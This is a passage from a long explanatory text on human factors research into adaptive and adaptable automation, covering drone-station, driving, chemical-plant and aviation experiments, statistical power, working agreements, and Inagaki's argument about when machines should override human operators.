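where $d$ is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual test of significance, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. With 12 people per group, $d$ is about 1.14. A difference that large would put the average person using the better scheme ahead of 87 percent of the people using the other. A difference of 0.35, Johnson's pooled estimate for performance, would require 128 people per group.

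Even if two groups of 12 had the same average score, either scheme could still have a large advantage. To show that the schemes are practically equal, researchers must decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 86 people per group, even if the averages were identical.

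Experimenters need fewer people when everyone uses both schemes, as in the ALOA comparison, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If people's scores under the two schemes have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error with 12 people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.8)}{12}} \approx 0.18$$

standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for two separate groups of 12. The disadvantage is that habits learned under one scheme may carry over to the other. Someone who has just spent an hour choosing levels may watch an automatic trigger more critically than someone who has never had the choice.

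### When the machine knows the right moment

A driving experiment showed a clearer difference. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022), 24 people drove a simulated car whose steering could be slow or fast. With fast steering, the front wheels turned twice as far for the same movement of the steering wheel, which helps in sharp curves but makes the car harder to hold steady on a straight road. The experiment tests who should change the setting, although the setting is not a level of automation, since the driver steers throughout.

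Each person drove the same 14.3-kilometre route four times at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour. The route had a stretch of slow traffic to overtake, a straight and a series of curves. The steering stayed slow on one drive and fast on another. On another drive, the car changed the steering at three set places, such as 100 metres before the curves. On the remaining drive, the driver changed it with buttons behind the steering wheel, and an arrow on the dashboard recommended the same changes at the same places.

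In the curves, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car changed the setting. When drivers changed it themselves, some used the slow setting for part of the curves, and one used it for all of them. They also had to decide when to press the button, and they changed the setting 5.5 times per drive on average, while the car changed it three times.

In the overtaking section, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in effort. Melman and colleagues suggest that this was because the car changed its steering while people were still weaving through traffic, which made the change harder to anticipate. About five drivers returned late to slow steering after the traffic thinned, apparently because they had missed or ignored the arrow. But about ten switched to fast steering for the curves before the arrow appeared. People can therefore switch sooner than a trigger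 would if they see what is coming, though they can also switch later if they are busy.

The drivers' preferences did not follow their performance. When asked to choose, 11 preferred to let the car make the changes and 13 preferred to make the changes themselves. When they ranked all four drives, 12 put the automatic changes first but 10 put them third or fourth, while only 4 ranked their own control that low. Drivers who liked slow steering could leave it on, and they tended to choose it more.

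Melman and colleagues used a stricter significance test than usual because they made four comparisons for each measure. With 24 people, an average difference had to exceed 0.553 times the standard deviation of the individual differences to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that size, the experiment would detect it only about half the time. The differences in the curves passed this test, but smaller ones elsewhere could easily have gone undetected.

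The experiment favoured the automatic system, because the designers knew the road and could decide in advance where to put every change. It also favoured the drivers' own control, because an arrow told them when to switch. At the drone station, nobody knows exactly when the pictures will pile up, so an automatic trigger would make more mistakes and an operator would have less advice about when to switch.

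Adaptive automation does worse when its criteria for changing levels are poor. Melman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants found these criteria confusing or inappropriate. Participants reported more workload and liked the system less than when they changed the level themselves. But when they controlled the level, they often chose the highest one and had little left to do. Adaptable automation can therefore become static automation at a high level that the operator has chosen.

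### Does having the choice help?

Comparing adaptable with adaptive automation can't show whether letting the operator choose a level is useful in itself, because the adaptive system may have a bad trigger. Comparing adaptable automation with a fixed level avoids this problem. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, at Idaho National Laboratory, which studies automation for future nuclear plants. They noted that earlier studies had mostly compared adaptable automation with fully manual or fully automatic control, and rarely with a fixed level in between.

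Their first experiment had 101 students run a simulated chemical plant and found no difference between adaptable automation and a fixed intermediate level. But the students had little training, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. The students also handed a similar number of actions to the automation in both conditions, so the two conditions may have been too alike to produce different results.

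For the second experiment, 16 laboratory employees spent ten hours each on an improved version. They could not start the scored trials until they had run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. The job was to keep seven quantities within limits, including the temperature of a water tank and the strength of a chemical in two mixing tanks. Everyone worked at four levels of automation:

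- Manual: the operator controlled every valve, pump and heater.
- Intermediate: the software suggested a correction when something was about to go out of range, and carried it out if the operator agreed.
- Adaptable: the operator could hand over any of four sections of the plant, as long as the sections before it were also automatic.
- Automatic: the software ran everything, but the operator could take over any valve or pump.

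During each 20-minute trial, a customer changed an order twice and something failed twice. For example, a pump might gradually slow down without an alarm. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that at least one quantity was out of range.

| Level | Before a new order | During the change | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
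| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Adaptable automation did better than the intermediate level in normal operation but worse after a fault. Le Blanc's group had hoped it would do better in both, because an operator who chooses what to automate should understand the plant well enough to take over. Situation awareness scores were the same at both levels. Participants averaged 5.74 out of 6 on questions about recent events, which they answered while the simulation was paused, but scores that close to the maximum left little room to show an improvement.

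The adaptable results fall between the intermediate and automatic ones in every column. This would be expected if participants handed much of the plant over to automation and only the amount of automation affected the results. Le Blanc and colleagues do not report how much each person handed over, so their results can't show whether the freedom to choose had an effect of its own.

Which level is best overall depends on how often faults occur relative to new orders. Over the three minutes around a new order plus the minute after a fault, adaptable automation had the lowest total time out of range, 21.3 seconds, compared with 22.2 for automatic, 23.6 for intermediate and 30.3 for manual. If there were two new orders for every fault, the automatic level would be lowest, at 27.7 seconds compared with 30.7 for adaptable automation. But a second out of range may be much more dangerous after a fault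 than during a routine change, so the operators of a nuclear plant would not weigh them equally.

These are differences between averages, without significance tests, and the 16 participants varied widely. After faults, the best participant had something out of range for an average of two seconds and the worst for 35 seconds. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 trials, while three had none. The gap of about one second between the adaptable and automatic totals is far too small to rely on.

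### Choosing how much to see

Operators might also benefit from choosing how much the automation explains. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with an aid that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission and was right 80 percent of the time. The basic display showed how heavily the aid weighted speed, fuel and avoiding detection. The detailed one also showed how it had scored each vehicle, including the effects of rain and other conditions. Participants used each display as a fixed setting, and at other times could choose between the two for each mission.

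The researchers expected people to study the details more carefully if they had asked to see them. In the first experiment, 73 students asked for the detailed display on 39 percent of missions, and 12 of them never asked for it. They tended to ask when a mission looked difficult, rating those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. A wrong choice on a high-risk mission reduced their bonus payment, but this larger penalty made no significant difference.

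Being able to choose the display did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted correct advice 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent with the basic display, but the fixed detailed display did just as well at 92 percent. Neither the choice nor the detailed display helped them reject more wrong advice. Participants also rated the workload higher in the session with a choice, even though it was half as long as the session with fixed displays.

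A second experiment with 88 students removed the preview of each mission and gave each display its own block of trials. Participants chose the detailed display 43 percent of the time. Having the choice again made them no more accurate, but this time it did not significantly increase their workload. They trusted the aid more when they could choose than when they had only the basic display. This is a mixed result for designers, because trust that rises without accuracy can lead people to accept more bad advice.

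These experiments were much larger than most in this field, but they could still have missed a small benefit of choosing. Tatasciore's group calculated that 73 people would give a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, the size earlier studies had found for the detailed display itself. The benefit of choosing could be smaller than that. With 88 people, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 would be about 80 percent, and a smaller effect would often go undetected.

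There was also little to gain from choosing well between the two displays, because they worked almost equally well. Averaged over all the trials, the detailed display did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, although it did when the researchers combined these results with four earlier experiments. A stronger test would use tasks where the detailed display clearly helps on some missions and gets in the way on others.

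### Who chooses which level

People offered the same levels of automation choose very differently. In the ALOA comparison, Ruff and Calhoun found a very strong correlation between extraversion and the level chosen for image analysis. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed its answer, while less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which it waited for their consent.

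This evidence doesn't justify assigning automation levels by personality. Correlations from small samples are very imprecise. If 12 people produced a correlation of 0.7, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. An extravert's preference for the high level also doesn't show that it is best for that person.

A related danger is that researchers who look for many links between personality and performance will find some by chance. Ruff and Calhoun report many significant links in another ALOA experiment, which had 12 participants and fixed levels of automation. Most involved extraversion and a trait labelled "Emotion", both measured by questionnaire. People with high Emotion scores planned routes more accurately at both levels of automation, but allocated targets more accurately only when automation was high. Testing five traits against speed and accuracy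 on four tasks takes 40 tests, and about two would be significant even if personality had no effect.

In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) predicted that people who are poor at focusing their attention and shifting it between tasks, a skill called attentional control, would want more automation. They gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control and asked how much computer help they would like with an imaginary detection task. The lowest-scoring quarter wanted an average of 67.5 percent of the task automated, compared with 61.5 percent for the highest-scoring quarter.

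This difference is statistically significant but only about a third of a standard deviation. If a designer picked one person at random from each group, the one with poorer attentional control would want more help only about 59 percent of the time, so a setting based on the questionnaire would be wrong for many people.

Eighteen students from each group then did the real task, which was to pick out lines flashed on a screen, or tones, that lasted for less time than the rest. The software was right 90 percent of the time. The students could work alone, answer first and then see the software's answer, or veto the software's mistakes after it answered. They could also have the software answer for one side of the screen or one earphone while they answered first for the other.

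Almost nobody used this split arrangement, perhaps because it required two ways of working at once, as did the mixed levels that slowed people down in ALOA. Students with poor attentional control let the software answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the others, and worked alone 14 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but the link between attentional control and the level chosen was not statistically significant.

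The students' choices were often poor ones. Researchers measure how well someone tells targets from non-targets with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of targets the person identifies and $F$ the share of non-targets that the person mistakes for targets. The function $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Software that finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly picks 10 percent of non-targets has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Students who could choose their level averaged only 1.14 for the lines. On average, they would have done much better by letting the software answer and never overruling it.

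In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues gave 32 other students a fixed level. Those who could only veto the software's answers averaged 2.27 across lines and tones, while those who answered first and then saw its answer averaged 1.77. Thropp's group concludes that people performed better with a fixed level than when they could choose the level, and suggests that choosing took attention or that people didn't recognise when they needed help.

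That conclusion comes from comparing two separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. The averages for students who could choose their level also include answers they gave before seeing the software's, while the averages for fixed levels count only final answers, which makes the fixed levels look better. The stronger evidence against relying on people's choices is that the students did worse than the software on the lines but still spent much of their time at levels where their own answers came first.

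For the tones, people with fixed levels averaged 2.84, better than the software alone, so keeping a person involved was worthwhile for the tones but not for the lines. A designer who wanted to match levels to individuals would learn more by measuring each person's accuracy on each task than by asking about their personality. But to measure accuracy, the station must have the correct answers, which is rarely possible during a mission.

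### The case for adaptable automation

Gloria Calhoun, who took part in the ALOA experiments, later argued in the journal *Human Factors* for adaptable rather than adaptive automation. The report with Ruff makes a testable argument for that position, that delegating keeps the operator involved. If this is right, operators who control the level of automation should notice more of what is happening and cope better when the automation fails, and these benefits should be worth the extra work.

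The evidence on noticing mildly favours adaptable control. ALOA participants detected changes slightly better with it, and the process-control group that set its own level of automation managed the system more actively. In the more recent experiment by Vogl's group, Army aviators also understood the situation better when they decided whether to transfer a task. But the Idaho participants showed no such benefit over a fixed intermediate level.

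Whether people cope better with failures under adaptable automation depends on the alternative. After a fault at the Idaho plant, participants with adaptable automation had something out of range for 11.9 seconds, which was better than the 16.7 seconds with full automation but worse than the 7.0 with the intermediate level. Operators who delegate are involved mainly when they give the order. Someone who hands over three sections of a plant and then watches them for 15 minutes is in much the same position as the operator of a fixed automatic system. The intermediate level required repeated decisions, which may have kept people more involved than a single choice did.

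The extra work measurably slowed image analysis and worsened steering in curves. In both cases the automatic system had a usable signal, either task scores or a known position on the road. Without such a signal, an adaptive system may make so many badly timed changes that it harms performance more than the operator's extra work would. None of these experiments varied the quality of the signal to find how poor it must be for this to happen.

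Greater confidence is a weaker argument for adaptable automation than acceptance, because confidence helps only if it matches people's accuracy. Operators may switch off a system they dislike, and far fewer drivers ranked their own control near the bottom than ranked the automatic changes there. Adaptable systems can also be easier to build. A car that lets the driver change the steering doesn't need a map of every curve, and a drone station that waits for an order doesn't need to estimate the operator's workload.

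The aviators' results support letting people make the final decision, but the software prompted the aviators each time, so they did not have to recognise for themselves that they needed help.

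## Can the person and the machine share the decision to switch?

Changing the level of automation involves noticing that a change is needed, choosing the change, and authorising it. The person and the machine can divide these tasks between them. The Army aviators who approved or refused each transfer did only the authorising.

In *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, a 2020 presentation on how a few people might control many drones, Shively and Sadler describe three ways a software agent can deal with a problem. The agent can act and inform the operator, announce a solution and carry it out unless the operator intervenes, or offer several options and wait for a choice. A designer can handle a change in the level of automation in similar ways, or let the operator decide on it before the mission. The table shows three such designs at the drone station.

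| Design | At the drone station | If the operator does nothing | When the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | A message asks whether the software should start entering labels | The level stays the same | During the busy period |
| Veto | A message announces that the software will start in ten seconds | The level changes | During the busy period, and only to stop the change |
| Agreement in advance | The operator sets the queue length at which the software starts | The level changes at that length | Before take-off |

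The first two designs apply the Approval and Override grades of authority to the switch itself. An operator who is too busy to respond gets no help if the machine must wait for approval, and may get a change they would have refused if the machine switches unless they veto it.

Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003) reports a computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki that compared similar arrangements for single actions. The simulation modelled the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The procedure took the least time on average when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed the operator afterwards. Waiting for the operator's approval was not the best option on either measure. No real operators took part, so the ranking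 depends on how reliable the modellers assumed the people and the equipment to be.

### Reminding the operator to choose

A prompt helps an operator who hasn't noticed the need for a change, but it also takes attention. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) proposed an on-screen assistant for a person controlling several ground robots. It would suggest what to do next and draw attention to critical problems, and the operator could switch it off. Freedy and colleagues shared the worry that a system could become too unpredictable if it made changes without the user's approval. Their paper describes a design and has no results.

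By 2011, a year before the process-control experiment described earlier, Sauer's group had compared three ways of choosing the level of automation in a similar simulation, dividing 60 people among them. With free choice, operators had to think of making a change themselves. Prompted choice added a reminder, and forced choice required a decision. Everyone trained for four hours and then worked for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

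All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. This is some evidence against the worry that people under stress will fail to ask for help. But noise is much harder to miss than a growing queue of pictures. Every participant also had some choice, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed high level would have protected them equally well.

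Forced choice had marginal advantages over the other two. If each group had 20 people, the experiment had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.89 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from prompting. A forced decision may help because people otherwise leave the automation level unchanged, as many users of office software do with their settings.

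Inagaki summarises several older experiments with mixed results on whether the person or the system should start a change. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when a system switched by itself rather than preparing the switch and asking for approval. Harris and colleagues (1994) found that leaving the switch to the person could be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In a 1993 experiment by the same group, tired participants were less likely to turn the automation on even when they were supposed to. A reminder might have helped them, though they could also have dismissed it.

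### Working agreements

A working agreement lets the operator make the decision before the busy period. It is a written division of tasks, with conditions for changing it, that the operator can inspect and edit. Robert Gutzwiller, Douglas Lange and colleagues developed the idea for the Task Manager in IMPACT, a control station for a dozen vehicles. Their software looks for new tasks, for example by recognising phrases in chat messages, and assigns each one to a person, a program or both. The agreement limits which tasks the software may assign to whom, and when. Within those limits, the developers wanted the software to weigh how well each candidate does the task against how much attention the operator has left. One simple measure of the operator's remaining attention is how often they have recently missed a deadline.

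An operator with three drones might make the following agreement before take-off.

| Task | Normal arrangement | Condition for a change | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label pictures from drones 2 and 3 | The software suggests and the operator confirms | More than ten pictures are waiting: the software enters the labels | Fewer than six pictures a minute are arriving |
| Label pictures from drone 1 | The software suggests and the operator confirms | None | Not applicable |
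| Fly around an obstacle | The software proposes a route and the operator approves it | No answer in ten seconds: the drone takes the route if it stays north of the railway | After each obstacle |
| Report to headquarters | The operator sends every report | None | Not applicable |

While the drones are over the town, 15 pictures arrive every minute, five from each drone. If the operator can label six a minute, the queue grows by nine a minute and passes ten after a little over a minute. The software then enters the labels for drones 2 and 3 without an order from the operator, who is left with five pictures a minute from drone 1, over the street that matters. The condition for returning to normal depends on the arrival rate, which the software's labeling doesn't change, so the software keeps labeling while the drones are still over the town.

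Writing the agreement might take five minutes, while the order it replaces takes 15 seconds. The operator gains because those five minutes come before take-off, when there is time to think and perhaps ask a colleague. But the operator still has to make the decision, and with less information. If a suspect truck drives out of drone 1's street and into drone 2's, the software will label the most important pictures of the mission without confirmation. To prevent this, the operator has to notice the problem and edit the agreement during the busiest minute, which is what the agreement was supposed to avoid.

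The operator can at least look up the rule, and Gutzwiller's group also displays separate lists of the software's tasks and the operator's. If the software takes over work because it wrongly judges the operator to be overloaded, the operator can see this in the lists. Lange and Gutzwiller add an "ultimate override", which lets the operator take full control of a process whatever the agreement specifies. They believe agreements make automation more predictable and so increase trust, but they leave experiments on the effects to future work.

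Some evidence suggests that the act of switching itself hurts performance and adds to workload. In one experiment, half of the participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each of the others was yoked to one of them, receiving automation at the same times without having to ask. Those who had the button did worse on a resource-management task and reported a higher workload. Among them, those who pressed it more often also did worse at tracking. An agreement on when to switch would spare the operator these requests, but the operator would have to work out the rules beforehand, which the yoked participants did not.

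Gutzwiller's group drew on Dutch naval research. In *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx tested adaptive automation that used a hybrid trigger with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. They found an overall efficiency effect of 60 percent and no negative side effects. This is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing work close to their own jobs. However, the figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much any agreement about the division of work contributed. Eight people are also too few to rule out side effects that are uncommon or slow to appear.

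### When seconds decide

An operator can agree to a takeover in advance only if someone has foreseen the situation. Inagaki has argued for more than two decades that in some situations the machine should have the final authority, even when the person would have decided otherwise. He starts from Rouse's 1988 point that people with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help.

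Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Every take-off has a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, so the pilot may be unsure and hesitate.

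Inagaki compared the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the loss from giving it to the computer. A much simplified version of the comparison is

$$\text{pilot} = (1-h)\,e_p L + hD \qquad\qquad \text{computer} = e_c L$$

Here $h$ is the chance that the pilot hesitates too long, $D$ is the loss from that delay, $e_p$ and $e_c$ are the chances that the pilot and the computer decide wrongly, and $L$ is the loss from a wrong decision. The table uses invented numbers, with $h$ at 10 percent, $e_p$ at 2 percent and $L$ at 100.

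| Situation | Loss from delay ($D$) | Computer's error rate ($e_c$) | Expected loss, pilot | Expected loss, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 2 | 5% | 2.0 | 5 |
| Almost at V1 | 100 | 5% | 11.8 | 5 |
| Almost at V1, with a poor sensor | 100 | 15% | 11.8 | 15 |

The pilot is the better judge in all three rows, but near V1 the pilot often decides too late. If the pilot never hesitated, the expected loss would be 2 at any speed and the pilot should always decide. A computer that raises too many false alarms should not decide even at V1.

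Inagaki's full model leads to similar conditions. The pilot should have the authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation. He concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to a person.

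He also considered whether a better display could make the transfer unnecessary. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. A display that showed "go" or "abort" would spare them this judgment. According to his model, a pilot who always keeps the authority needs such a display. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in 1999, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

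Some combat aircraft give the computer a limited form of this authority. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps because they are unconscious, the computer waits until almost no time is left, then takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

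A machine can also have authority to finish what the person has started. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded to a ground warning with full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that an automatic retraction system could have prevented the crash. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the crew's intention would have been fairly clear.

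Inagaki has since extended the argument to cars. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (2011), he discusses the need for driver-assistance systems that can take authority from the driver for safety. Drivers have less training than pilots, so they may be less able to respond correctly in the last second. They are also less likely to understand why the car has taken over. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), he and Thomas Sheridan argue more generally that the principle that "the human must have final authority over the automation" is correct only in some contexts.

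### The case for keeping the person in charge

The principle they criticise comes from human-centred automation, which Charles Billings, David Woods and others developed for aircraft. Inagaki himself gives one of the strongest reasons for it. The computer that decides when to take over can fail because of broken hardware, a software error or bad data. If it has the authority to take over, such a failure could make it do so wrongly, so operators may have to keep checking it. This constantly adds to their work in exchange for help they rarely need.

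Another reason for the ultimate override, which Lange and Gutzwiller point out, is that the person is often legally responsible for an outcome and the automated system is not. It is hard to hold a drone operator responsible for a label that the software entered against the operator's wishes. An operator who agreed in advance to let the software enter labels is more clearly responsible, though perhaps not for a case that neither the operator nor the designer had imagined.

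People may also know something that the machine's sensors don't register. Inagaki's take-off example is unusually favourable to the computer because there are only two options, the right one depends mostly on speed and the state of the aircraft, and engineers can estimate the losses beforehand. Most decisions at the drone station are different. For example, whether to stop confirming the labels from drone 2 depends on what the mission is trying to find, which may have changed in a radio call a minute earlier, and a delay of several seconds does little harm. An expected-loss calculation like Inagaki's would then favour the operator, as it does far below V1.

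Dividing authority badly between the person and the machine can be worse than giving it all to either one. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot knew the mode was on but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and kept pushing the nose down to land. The autopilot compensated for this pressure by pitching the aircraft up more strongly, so the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. A rule giving either one clear priority would have ended the conflict, but the pilot had no quick way to establish one.

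Users mostly prefer high automation with a way to step in. Shively and Sadler asked ten licensed drone pilots to talk through situations in which one person handled many aircraft, from normal flight to several problems at once. On average, the pilots preferred high automation with the option of controlling a vehicle, though two wanted full automation in every situation. They thought they could normally manage an average of 12.8 aircraft, with answers ranging from 5 to 20. Because they were discussing examples and not controlling aircraft, the range probably reflects how differently they imagined the job.

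Inagaki accepts that his calculations leave designers to find out how people react when a machine overrides them for safety, and whether they come to rely on it so much that they become reluctant to act themselves. If the computer is given authority over engine failures near V1 because pilots may hesitate, pilots who expect it to handle every such failure may hesitate more often.

### Current advice on handovers

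In the US Army's review of adaptive automation for pilots, Vogl and colleagues favour automation that can take over quickly from an incapacitated pilot, but they also recommend that pilots always be able to intervene manually. The two are compatible if a pilot who has recovered, or was never incapacitated, can take back control from the automation.

For the handover, they advise clear signals of when and why control is moving, and ample warning before the automation gives control back. They also want handovers to be "seamless", which is sensible if it means that the aircraft doesn't lurch, but a transfer so smooth that the pilot misses it would cause mode errors. A system can give ample warning when it predicts that it is approaching its limits, but not when a sensor suddenly fails. A ground-avoidance system that waited to give ample warning would act too late.

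The review's advice on practice has more direct support. In a simulated lunar landing by Marquez and Ramirez (2014), people detected automation failures more accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend training with frequent failures, along with periods of manual control during automated operation. This training may not fully prepare crews for equipment that fails once a year, because the high failure rate may itself keep people alert.

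The reviewers drew 40 specific recommendations from the 13 studies that used adaptive automation, then synthesized them into the ten main ones. The studies ranged from holographic checklists to disorientation in flight, and the reviewers considered them too different to compare directly. The advice about signals and warnings comes from research published in 1996 and 2004. It is reasonable, but the recent studies did not test it against an alternative.

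In the 2026 work on uncrewed boats, such decisions can be written down as team design patterns. Each pattern is a reusable template, with a diagram, that sets out who does what in a team of people and machines, what each must be able to do, and the expected advantages and drawbacks. Van Tuijn and colleagues intend these patterns to help designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers discuss the same arrangement before anyone builds it. In their mixed pattern, the operator must understand what is automated and what isn't, be able to interpret raw sensor data, and be able to judge ranked options under time pressure. A navy could use this list to decide what to train its crews to do, or to reject the pattern because they could not meet the requirements.

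One proposal for handovers is to choose the execution mode for each kind of action before the mission, much as in a working agreement. Routine manoeuvres might run automatically, with the operator informed afterwards and able to override them where that is still physically possible. Critical actions can be "hard-locked" to human approval, so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution during the mission. The lock protects against an overloaded operator handing over too much, and against a mode error in which someone believes an action still needs consent when it doesn't.

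But locking a critical action to this mode would not ensure that a person had approved it, because the system can also act when the countdown runs out. To ensure approval for an action such as firing a weapon, the designer would also have to remove the countdown and accept that the boat will do nothing if its operator can't answer. Keeping the countdown is probably safer for actions such as avoiding a collision. The designers present the scheme as a concept, and the experts' evaluations did not measure whether operators remembered which actions were locked.
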